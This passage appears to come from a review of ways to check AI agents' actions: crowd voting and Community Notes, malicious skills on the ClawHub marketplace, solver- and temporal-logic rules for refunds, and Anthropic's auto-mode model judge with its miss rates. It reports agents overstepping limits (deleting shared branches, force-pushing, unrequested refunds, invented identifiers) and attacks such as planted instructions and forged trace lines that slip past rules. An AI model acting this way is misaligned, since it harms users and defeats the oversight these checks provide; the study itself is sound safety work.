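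Miroyan and colleagues emphasise that their analysis is correlational. Answers with irrelevant citations may win because of something else users like, such as length, since longer answers also won more often. Whatever the cause, a vote for an answer is little evidence that its citations support its claims. In a check of 100 votes, expert annotators agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for random voting. Miroyan and colleagues treat the votes as personal preferences and do not claim that the winning answer is correct.

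Open voting also needs filtering. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a four-day public vote in which only 1,291 of 1,685 votes passed basic checks, mainly whether the voter had had time to read both answers. Voters judged both answers bad in 129 of the valid votes (10%). That option matters for checking because the better answer may still be unacceptable.

A few projects apply the same idea to agents' actions. In *CoArena* (2026), a user submits a task, two agents each carry it out on a computer desktop, and the user chooses between the runs without knowing which agent did which. *BrowserArena* (2025) recruited participants through Prolific, a site for paid studies, and also had them mark which steps of a web task had gone wrong. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) lets people vote up or down on each step a research agent takes and on individual passages of its report.

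Votes on steps are more useful to a checker than votes on whole answers, because they show where a run failed. But all these votes compare agents in order to rank them, and people cast them after the agents have acted. *BrowserArena* even ignored votes that both agents were bad, since it was meant to measure partial progress. A shop could reasonably use such rankings to choose an agent, but not to decide whether to approve a particular refund.

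### Community Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI systems to write Community Notes, but only people can rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of labour. The AI writers search the web before they draft a note, so Community Notes is the best large example of a crowd checking AI systems that use tools.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes by people on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI's notes more highly on average. Among raters in the centre, the advantage was about ten percentage points.

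Yet only 13% of the AI's notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18% of the human notes. Timing probably explains much of the gap. X released a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, people had usually written first. The AI's notes had a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes, and the scoring formula pulls notes with few ratings towards zero. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18). The difference in how many reached "helpful" status was then not statistically significant.

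Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that one AI writer, built by the company that runs Community Notes, produced 52% of the notes shown on X in June 2026. They also report that the daily number of notes rated helpful had risen by 86% since AI writers were introduced. These figures come from the company's staff, but the ratings and the scoring software are public.

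Crowd checking is now limited by raters' attention. A note needs about ten ratings before it can be shown, and 54% of the notes without a verdict have fewer than that. To save raters' time, the company's AI writer discards drafts that seem unlikely to succeed and withdraws some notes after as few as three ratings. More ratings don't guarantee a verdict. Among human-written notes that had received at least ten ratings or a verdict, 10.4% were judged helpful and 9.0% not helpful, so about four in five remained undecided. That is tolerable for public notes, where a wrong note may do more harm than a missing one, but a shop that needs to know whether to send an email can't use a check that usually gives no answer.

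These studies show that people with different politics approve of AI-written notes, but neither measures how often the notes are accurate. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but that study was published before the company admitted AI writers. The company now trains one of its models on what raters have found helpful, which creates the same incentive that Nakano and colleagues worried about in 2021. An expert audit of a random sample of AI-written notes would show whether raters' approval is still a sign of accuracy.

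### Ratings in a marketplace for agent skills

A crowd can also vet the tools that agents use. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with code, that an agent can use to do a new task. The agent will follow the instructions, so a malicious skill can make it act against its owner. Users of the OpenClaw agent share skills through a marketplace called ClawHub, where each skill has a download count and ratings.

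These signals failed in early 2026, when attackers inflated download counts and ratings so that their malicious skills appeared above legitimate ones. Users who trusted the crowd were therefore more likely to install malware. The firm Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) gives a later count of 824 as the marketplace grew, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that another security group attributed at least 1,184 to twelve accounts. Many of the malicious skills stole passwords, access keys or cryptocurrency wallets.

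Publishing a skill required only a week-old GitHub account, which *ASTELD* (2026) identifies as the root cause. Ratings are much less reliable when anyone can make a dozen accounts and wait a week. By contrast, contributors to the Community Notes pilot needed a verified phone number, and the scoring system that Wojcik and colleagues describe ignored people who had rated fewer than ten notes or whose early ratings often turned out wrong. These two rating-history filters removed roughly half of all raters and ratings.

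ClawHub shows that raw popularity is a poor check, but it is a weak test of careful crowd checking. Security firms uncovered the campaign, and it is unclear how much users' reports contributed. A marketplace could show how much such reports help by publishing, for each malicious skill, when a user first reported it and how many people had installed it by then. If reports usually came before most installations, the case for community reporting would be much stronger.

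### Which of an agent's actions a crowd could check

Very little of this evidence concerns live tool calls. Paid workers checked finished answers, arena users voted on completed runs, and Community Notes raters judged notes proposed for public posts. None of these studies had a crowd approve or block an agent's action before it took effect, so using crowds that way would mean extrapolating from the evidence.

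Crowds look most promising for public claims that ordinary readers can check against a source and that don't need an immediate answer. The shop's help pages fit this description, as does a skill the shop is thinking of installing next month. Even here, Wojcik and colleagues' review shows mixed results from earlier research comparing crowds with professional fact-checkers. In one study, small, politically balanced groups predicted whether most fact-checkers would call a headline true. In another, a large enough panel of informed laypeople outperformed three expert journalists. But other researchers found that well-informed crowd workers did worse than professionals, even with help from algorithms.

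Live approval is much harder because checking takes time. Liu and colleagues' workers needed about four minutes per answer. If a coding agent makes 40 tool calls in a row and each waits four minutes for a verdict, checking adds 2 hours and 40 minutes, even if five workers are always free to start at once. Community Notes is slower still. In June 2026, half the posts were already more than three hours old when they reached even the fastest of the lists from which AI writers choose, and no one had yet rated a note. Such a delay is harmless for a decision about a new skill and might be acceptable for a refund, but it is too long for an agent in the middle of a conversation with a customer.

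A company can't use most open crowds to check work that involves private data. To check the refund for order 1042, five strangers would have to see the customer's purchase and perhaps their address, which would itself be a data leak. Removing names helps only sometimes, because the details a checker needs often identify the customer. The company could use its own employees instead, but it would lose much of the size and variety that make a crowd attractive.

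Specialist work is also difficult to check because even experts make mistakes and disagree with each other. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level experts checked difficult claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. Working alone with limited time, they were right on only 60.8% of the claims with known answers. In *NewsBench* (2026), expert evaluators checking claims in AI-written news answers had an agreement score of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

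Supporters of crowds can fairly cite these results against relying on a single expert, but the results don't support using a crowd of non-experts. Non-experts will probably do worse on such claims and may be right less than half the time, in which case adding voters makes the majority less accurate. Even a vote among experts would gain little. If the claims were yes-or-no questions and the errors independent, a majority of three such experts would be right about 66% of the time, at three times the cost. On claims this hard, the money may well be better spent on giving one expert more time than on adding two more votes.

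## The case for automated checks that follow fixed rules

Software can catch a $400 refund on a $40 kettle without an expert or a crowd. It compares the refund with the order record almost instantly, before any money moves. Supporters of rule-based checks, whose verdicts follow from written conditions, think many of an agent's costliest mistakes can be caught this way. Because the check runs outside the model, an agent can't skip it, even if it has misread its instructions or a customer has talked it into something. Every refund is tested against the same rule, and anyone who doubts a verdict can read the rule and run it again on the same facts.

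### From formats to proofs

Rules range from simple tests of a single argument to proofs about everything a program could do.

| Check | Example at the shop | A mistake it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Types and formats | The order number has four digits and the amount is a positive number | Refunding order 1024 instead of 1042 |
| Limits on values | No refund above $200 | $190 back on a $40 kettle |
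| Confirming the result | After the call, read the order again and see whether $40 has gone out | A $40 refund that nobody asked for |
| Order of calls | Verify the customer's identity before any refund | The wrong amount, sent to a verified customer |
| Proof | No input can make the refund program pay out more than the customer paid | A refund within that limit that the return policy forbids |

Checking a tool call's result comes too late to stop a bad refund, but it is an easy way to guard against false reports. If issue_refund returns an error, the software can hold back the email promising the money, even if the agent treats the refund as complete.

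### The refund rule as a logical condition

Suppose the shop's rule is "refund only after identity is verified, and never more than was paid". For a refund of amount a on order o, a programmer could write it as

allowed(o, a) ⇔ verified(owner(o)) ∧ a > 0 ∧ refunded(o) + a ≤ paid(o)

where ⇔ means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and". The term refunded(o) is the amount the shop has already returned on the order. Without it, the agent could refund $40 twice and both calls would pass. The English sentence doesn't mention earlier refunds, so the programmer had to think of them.

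If the agent proposes a $400 refund on order 1042, the check works like this:

1. The software intercepts the call before it reaches the payment system.
2. It collects the facts: the shop has verified the customer, who paid $40 and has had nothing back.
3. It gives the rule, the facts and the statement "allowed(1042, 400)" to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of logical statements true together.
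4. The statements require 0 + 400 ≤ 40, so no values work. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", and the software blocks the call.
5. The software tells the agent which statements clash. The agent proposes $40 instead, the solver returns "satisfiable", and the refund goes out.

A solver is hardly needed for a single comparison, but it is more useful when dozens of conditions interact, as in an airline's rules on fares, membership levels and cancellation deadlines.

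Step 5 can approve a call that breaks the rule, because "satisfiable" means only that some set of values fits. If the software has no record of whether the shop verified the customer, the solver can set that value to true, and the refund goes through. A safer method is to use the solver to check whether the call could break the rule, given the recorded facts, and to block the call if it could.

### Solver-checked policies in customer service

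Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, built a solver check for the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to Yao and colleagues' benchmark. The GPT-4.1 agent had up to three chances to revise its plan after the check blocked a call. Among calls that tried to change something, the share that were invalid fell from roughly half without the check to 29% with it. The agent also made fewer correct changes, and its overall success rate rose only slightly. Its consistency improved more. The rate of success on four attempts in a row was 26% lower than on a single attempt with the check, and 40% lower without it.

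One likely reason the invalid share was as high as 29%, even though the method uses formal logic, is that a language model, GPT-4o, read the conversation and filled in the facts for the solver. If a fact is wrong, the solver's conclusion can be wrong even when its logic is correct. The shop could avoid some of these factual errors by taking the amount paid from its own database. An agent can also book the wrong flight without breaking any rule.

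*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Agent-C. Before an agent can open an order, the system checks directly that the agent has looked up the customer by email, that the lookup succeeded, and that this customer owns the order. The researchers tested Agent-C on retail and airline tasks.

| Model | Compliance with the rules, without → with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without → with Agent-C |
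|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |

The perfect compliance largely follows from the design, since Agent-C never lets through a call that its rules forbid. The rise in completed tasks is more informative, because a strict checker could have stopped the agent from finishing some tasks. When a call breaks a rule, Agent-C has the model generate another until one passes or the retries run out. With open-weight models, it can back up in the middle of a call and change a single argument.

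In one test, a customer insisted on a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card, which Sonnet 4.5's instructions didn't allow. On its own, the model tried to send the refund to PayPal anyway. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person.

### Rules about the order of calls

A rule about order has to take account of the whole run so far. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens when, can express such a rule in one line:

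□ ∀c (refund(c) → ◆ verified(c))

- □ means "at every step of the run".
- ∀c means "for every customer c".
- refund(c) is true at a step where the agent issues a refund to c.
- → means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too".
- ◆ means "at this step or some earlier one".
- verified(c) is true at the step where the shop confirms c's identity.

Verifying one customer doesn't permit a refund to another, because the same c appears on both sides of the formula. The software enforces the rule by adding the proposed call to the trace and testing the formula before the call runs.

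That works because the formula depends only on what has already happened. By contrast, "Every refund must eventually lead to an email" would be □ (refund → ◇ email), where ◇ means "at this step or some later one". A checker can only score this rule at the end of a run, because until then the email might still come.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) turns rules of this kind into a compliance score. Each rule has a weight, and the score is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. If the shop gives its identity and amount rules a weight of 3 each and its email rule a weight of 1, an agent that forgets only the email scores 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86.

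In one study, seven models carried out procedures that needed between 2 and 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. Every model did worst on the overall order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the right final answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order. Whether that matters depends on the task. Adding numbers in the wrong order harms nobody, but issuing a refund before verifying identity defeats the purpose of verifying.

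Elkoussy and Perez also compared two ways of enforcing the rules. The milder one blocked a call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it. This raised the average compliance score for five of the seven models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87, and slightly lowered it for the two that had scored highest without enforcement. The stricter one ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and three models scored lower under it than with no enforcement.

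Stopping a run can also cause harm, as Elkoussy and Perez point out. If the shop's agent has cancelled an order and the software stops it before the refund, the customer has neither the kettle nor the money. A rule therefore needs a plan for what happens after it blocks an action, such as undoing the earlier steps or handing the case to a person.

The same score can help train a model. Elkoussy and Perez used it as the main part of the reward for training a small model, and the model's accuracy on their full benchmark rose from 13% to 57%. It also improved on kinds of procedure that were not included in its training.

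### When the record lacks what the rule needs

An ordering rule is only as useful as the trace it is applied to. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from public security benchmarks through an existing program for checking temporal rules. In some runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent read, and in others a harmful task had been split into harmless-looking steps. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action, such as deleting something, making a payment or sending data outside the organisation.

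The rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks in one benchmark and 71.8% of 483 attack sequences in another. They also flagged 29.3% of the 123 ordinary runs in the first benchmark. If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, only about one alarm in 42 would be real at the first benchmark's rates. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing runs for people to review, but not for blocking actions.

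The main problem was the data. The runs in the first benchmark contained no approvals, because the user gave only one instruction, at the start. The rule "no payment without approval" therefore flagged every payment, and a list of risky words would have worked just as well. None of the security benchmarks recorded the time of each call, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old". Some other records do contain approvals. In τ-bench, where the agent must ask before it changes anything, 52.5% of recorded runs included the customer's explicit permission before the change.

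More specific rules did better where the trace contained the details they needed. On banking tasks, the general payment rule caught 79.2% of successful attacks and flagged 44.0% of ordinary runs. A rule that flagged only transfers to payees who had not appeared in earlier account data caught 70.0% and flagged 24.0%. For most purposes, the drop in false alarms is worth the additional missed attacks, though the false-alarm rates come from only 25 ordinary runs.

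An attacker who can write into the trace can also mislead the rule. When the researchers planted a line that looked like an account record, 94% of the transfers the payee rule had flagged passed as familiar. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent itself had made. None of the planted lines worked after that, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still get past the rule.

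Some harm leaves nothing in the trace that such a rule can detect. In a third benchmark, where most of the unsafe cases involved harms such as bad advice or leaked private information, the general rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones.

### What agents do after a block

Dantas and colleagues' survey relied on a single experiment for its finding that agents rarely finish a task safely even when a checker blocks most unsafe actions. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *The Verifier Tax*, using two small open-weight models on τ-bench. They compared three designs:

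- **Tool-Calling:** the software runs each call as soon as the model proposes it.
- **Triad:** the same model plans, proposes a call and then reviews it, using general guidance on what a correct call looks like.
- **Triad-Safety:** the reviewing step also receives the airline's or shop's written rules.

In both Triad designs, the agent could make up to three attempts per turn. If the reviewer rejected all of them, the last one ran anyway. The reviewer was a prompted model, so the experiment doesn't test fixed rules directly. But any system that blocks calls has to handle what the agent does next.

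Afterwards, a fixed script searched each trace for violations. A run that reaches the right final state is a safe success if it has no violations and an unsafe success if it has at least one.

| Model and tasks | Tool-Calling: safe / unsafe / failed | Triad: safe / unsafe / failed | Triad-Safety: safe / unsafe / failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% / 22.7% / 77.3% | 0.7% / 24.7% / 74.7% | 0.0% / 23.3% / 76.7% |
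| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% / 21.2% / 78.8% | 0.0% / 20.0% / 80.0% | 0.6% / 20.9% / 78.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% / 28.0% / 71.3% | 5.3% / 20.7% / 74.0% | 4.7% / 20.7% / 74.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% / 2.3% / 95.1% | 4.4% / 1.2% / 94.5% | 2.9% / 2.6% / 94.5% |

Review made a visible difference only for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks. With Triad-Safety, unsafe successes fell by about seven points, offset roughly equally by more safe successes and more failures. Each airline figure comes from 150 runs, so some of this change could be luck. The extra processing was clearer, since the Triad designs processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

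The table also shows that blocking can't explain the low rate of safe success in the survey's headline result, since the rate was already between 0% and 2.6% with no review. These models mostly failed, and when they succeeded, they usually broke a rule along the way.

The most common violation was using an invented identifier. In one retail run, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up the made-up name "John Doe" and the tool accepted it. GPT-OSS-20B used invented identifiers in 93.7% of its retail runs. This rate is hard to reconcile with the finding that the reviewer intercepted 94% of the model's non-compliant retail proposals, unless the 94% excludes most of the invented identifiers.

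A fixed rule is well suited to catching this failure. Software can require every customer ID or order number in a call to have appeared earlier in a customer message or tool output. Sah and colleagues proposed a similar check but did not test it.

Giving the agents more turns helped only up to a point. On airline tasks without review, GLM-4-9B's success rate rose from 14.7% after 10 turns to 28.7% after 30. GPT-OSS-20B stopped improving by about turn 15 in most settings. In a separate test on retail tasks, raising its limit from 15 turns to 30 increased its success rate from 3.2% to 5.2%, but raising the limit to 80 added nothing more, and safe success stayed near zero throughout. Problems also compounded within a run. Runs with both a rejection and a tool error succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither.

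Agent-C had the opposite effect on completed tasks, and stronger models are only part of the explanation. Kamath and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, on retail tasks. It completed 25.5% of them within the rules on its own, 9.6% with a model-based guard and 53.3% with Agent-C. This suggests that exact rules, combined with help finding a permitted call, matter a good deal. But the team that built Agent-C ran the comparison. An independent group could settle the question by running Agent-C and Triad-Safety with the same models on the same tasks.

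### Proofs that software can check

Runtime checks examine one run at a time, and tests try only some inputs, but a proof can cover every case. For the shop's refund program, a proof would show that no order, amount or sequence of calls can bring the total refunded above the total paid.

The most impressive recent example comes from theoretical computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be met together. Each condition specifies whether each of three statements should be true or false, and is met if at least one of them matches. With n statements, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Hundreds of papers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that, in the worst case, any method needs time that grows at least as fast as 2^(δn) for some fixed δ above zero.

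In October 2026, OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Its AI had found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(δn), however small δ is. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the model found the proof on 16 October, and that OpenAI checked it with the proof checker Lean the next day and published it on 26 October. Anthropic announced its own refutation the same day, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

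Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small core program checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions, the accepted axioms and earlier results, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails. The author's reputation and the elegance of the argument make no difference. The method therefore suits work by AI, since a model can write a persuasive paragraph that hides a gap.

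In September 2026, OpenAI announced a Lean-certified proof about the equations of fluid flow, and Scientific American wrote that the certification "all but guarantees its correctness". A bug in Lean's core could still cause it to accept a false proof, but a second checker makes that less likely. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic had a separately written program, nanoda, check Claude's proof of Valiant's conjecture as well.

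Lean cannot check whether the formal theorem is the one people intended. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, somebody has to read the formal definitions of a 3-SAT problem, an algorithm and its running time. If the definition of running time left out some time-consuming operation, Lean could correctly accept a proof of a much easier theorem.

Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time bound than OpenAI's paper. The weaker bound still refutes the exponential time hypothesis, but the paper's exact bound depends on the written argument.

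Even so, Lean saves readers a great deal of work. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, points out that for an earlier OpenAI release, someone checking the translation had to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. Readers still have to understand the result themselves. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, is helping to organise an independent review. In an interview published in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, he predicted that AI would do most of the solving and people would do the verifying and explaining, at least until next year.

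### The gap between a rule and its intention

Mathematicians already agree on the definition of 3-SAT, but a shop's return policy is harder to formalise because it was written for people who would fill in the gaps.

Winston and colleagues tried several ways of using software to translate the airline's 1,242-word policy into logic. A model working alone produced many syntax errors. Repeated repairs fixed the syntax but left out many of the rules. A commercial tool from Amazon covered about 95% of the policy, by a model's estimate, but mistranslated the cancellation rule as saying that a customer may cancel if they booked within the past 24 hours. A person would understand that later cancellations need some other justification, but in logic "if" does not mean "only if", so the solver allowed them without one. The final version needed manual review and correction.

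In one benchmark covered by Dantas and colleagues' survey, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was valid in form 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Newer models may well do better, and the survey gives this evidence its lowest certainty rating. Still, the gap between form and meaning is dangerous because a checker can run without errors on a mistranslated rule and give false assurance.

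Specialists can miss such a gap too. The retail policy in Kamath and colleagues' tests allows refunds to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card". Their formal condition accepts the original method or any payment name that contains the text "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, though the shop's refund tool might.

The best way to catch a loose rule is probably to test it as if it were a program. For the refund rule, a person could first write down which of these should pass: a $40 refund, a $41 refund, a second $40 refund and a refund to an unverified customer. The shop could then try each one. Winston and colleagues found some of their own loose rules by running the benchmark and seeing what got through. Near misses are especially useful because they show where the rule differs from what was intended.

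### Narrow rules for costly actions

Critics correctly object that rules cover only what someone thought to write down, and a better solver won't change that. The refund rule doesn't stop the agent from refunding a customer who wanted a replacement kettle. Nobody would have written a rule about saved pages before an engineer noticed the problem with flash sales.

Supporters reply that a rule can be valuable without covering everything, because some of an agent's possible mistakes do far more harm than others. The shop may never manage to write a rule for whether an email is polite, but it can write one that blocks any refund larger than the order's price. The agent could still refund the wrong customers, but it couldn't return more than $40 on a $40 order, however confused it was or whatever a customer had told it. It could also still refund every order the shop has ever filled, so the shop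 would want a daily limit on total refunds too.

This reply is convincing for payments, deletions and access to private records, where the conditions are fairly clear and mistakes are serious. It is weaker for writing and research, where most of the harm comes from the content. Dantas and colleagues suggest a similar division: block severe violations that a checker can identify with high certainty, and issue warnings for less certain risks. The results from Kekatos and colleagues support this division, since a rule that blocks every unapproved payment is of little use where nobody records approvals.

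The shop also has to decide what happens when no rule applies to a call. It can reasonably allow a call that looks up an order. It should block any call to a tool that moves money unless a rule explicitly permits it, so that forgetting a rule delays a refund instead of losing the money.

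## The case for automated review by another model

A second language model could stop the shop's agent from refunding a customer who wanted a replacement kettle, because the model can read the customer's message. Supporters of model review argue that much overreach involves ordinary actions that are allowed or not depending on what somebody asked for, in words that no rule-writer foresaw. Experts and crowds can read those requests too, but a model can read them for every action, usually within seconds.

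A model judge can approve or block an action before it runs, or grade a finished trace or output. The decision to approve or block has to be made while the agent waits, whereas grading can take several minutes and include opening every file the agent produced, so a judge that is good at one of these tasks may be bad at the other.

### How auto mode approves actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these permission prompts, and some turned them off altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative, as it stood in March 2026, in which a model judge answers in the user's place. Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

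1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So does anything the user has specifically allowed, although auto mode suspends permissions so broad that they would cover almost any command.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the developer can review them later in the project's version history.
3. The judge reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

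So auto mode is partly a rule-based check. Rules settle most actions, and the judge gets the ones that could do real damage.

For each of these, the judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's own explanations, since reasoning that led the agent to a bad action could also persuade the judge to approve it. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker. When Anthropic tried other combinations, adding the explanations and results made the judge worse at catching overreach. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but the judge then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

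With the results hidden, the judge can't determine whether an agent that cancels a job called "abc123" looked up that name or invented it. This matters because invented identifiers were the most common violation in Sah and colleagues' experiment, though a fixed rule could catch them.

The judge's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, with some exceptions. The judge must also treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one example from Anthropic's own incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and tried to delete them. Auto mode is meant to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own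 computer.

The judge works in two stages:

1. A fast stage produces a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it passes the action, the action runs.
2. If the fast stage flags the action, a slower stage looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before it answers.

If the slower stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode hands the decision to the user. In March, a run with no user present ended at that point. In the current version, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run but the agent keeps working. That suits long overnight jobs, but it means nothing stops an unattended agent that keeps attempting things it shouldn't.

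The judge has also changed, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March to Sonnet 5 by default now. It also receives the project's standing instructions and, before a command that would discard unsaved work, information about whether there is any.

### What the March 2026 error rates mean

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real cases of overreach and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

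| | False alarms on real calls | Misses on real overreach | Misses on artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through roughly one in nine of the overreaching actions that the fast stage had caught.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. (The 10 is assumed, since Anthropic gives no figure for it.) Then the two stages together produce:

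- dangerous actions caught: 10 × 0.83, or about 8
- harmless actions blocked: 9,990 × 0.004, or about 40
- share of blocks that are justified: 8 out of 48, or roughly one in six

The fast stage alone would catch about 9 of the 10 but also block about 850 harmless actions, so only one block in 92 would be justified. The argument for the slower stage is that few people would put up with that.

The share of justified blocks depends heavily on how many actions are assumed to be dangerous. If only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, about one block in fifty would be justified, compared with two in three if 100 in 10,000 were.

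Having only one justified block in six is less of a problem in auto mode than it would be in the shop's queue of held refunds, where a person had to clear each refund. In auto mode, the agent usually finds another way to do the job, and the user finds out only if blocks accumulate.

The misses are the bigger worry, and 52 cases are too few to estimate their rate precisely. Sampling error alone would allow a true miss rate from about 9% to 30%. If a company's agents make a million such calls a month, again assuming that 10 in 10,000 are dangerous, between about 90 and 300 dangerous actions would get through each month.

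The checker may perform worse than the 17% suggests. The 52 cases include only overreach that a person noticed, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast stage and to compare different inputs for the judge, and a checker tends to do better on cases that shaped its design.

Later results on deliberate attacks are encouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the judge more information about its surroundings, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved judge caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught,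 so the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. But a deliberate attack may be easier or harder to recognise than a helpful agent going a little too far, so the 7% can't replace the earlier 17%.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans in August 2026, after a study in which auto mode blocked many more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

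### Reading consent too broadly

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a developer says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the shared history of that change. The developer asked for a clean-up but didn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the judge treated that as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

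The same thing could easily happen at the shop if an employee types "make this right for her" and the agent refunds both of the customer's kettles. A judge looking for signs of approval will find one in the employee's request for something generous.

People find these cases difficult too. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of agents' side effects, three annotators classed 106 proposed changes as authorised or unauthorised without seeing the answer key. They reached a clear majority on only 78. The majority agreed with the key on 72 of those. The key called the other six unauthorised, but most of the annotators would have allowed them. A strict answer key can therefore make a judge's miss rate look worse than it would by a typical user's standards.

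According to Anthropic, the current version of auto mode has stricter rules for consent. The user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't specify the branch. An approval also covers only one action unless the user says otherwise. Users may have to type an extra sentence, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with losing a week's work. Running the new version on fresh cases of real overreach would show how much it helps.

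### An independent test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about maintaining software and servers. Each prompt makes clear what the user wants done but leaves open which items to change, how far the effects may reach or how much risk is acceptable. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with an answer key.

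| Actions counted | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 81.0% | – |
| The 160 that the judge reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The overall miss rate is higher because the other 93 actions were file edits inside the project. Auto mode allows these edits without a review, so every unauthorised one counts as a miss. A better judge would not reduce these misses, because auto mode does not send it these edits.

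The 70.3% figure measures the judge itself and is about four times Anthropic's 17%. As Ji and colleagues say, the two figures don't contradict each other, because the tests use very different requests. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, where the user has often made the limits fairly clear. AmPermBench consists entirely of requests with unclear limits, so it concentrates on the question of consent, which Anthropic had already found to be the judge's weak point.

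The judge missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and blocked the other 29.7%. It also blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it reviewed. These rates are more worrying together than either is alone, because users could not tell from a block on these requests whether the action was authorised.

This suggests that model review is useful when an agent exceeds a clear request, but close to useless when the request doesn't settle what the agent may do, because a reviewer can't recover a limit the user never stated. The obvious remedy is for the agent to ask. When three people worked through tasks from *Task Success Is Not Enough* themselves, they usually asked first if a task was ambiguous. Auto mode instead encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

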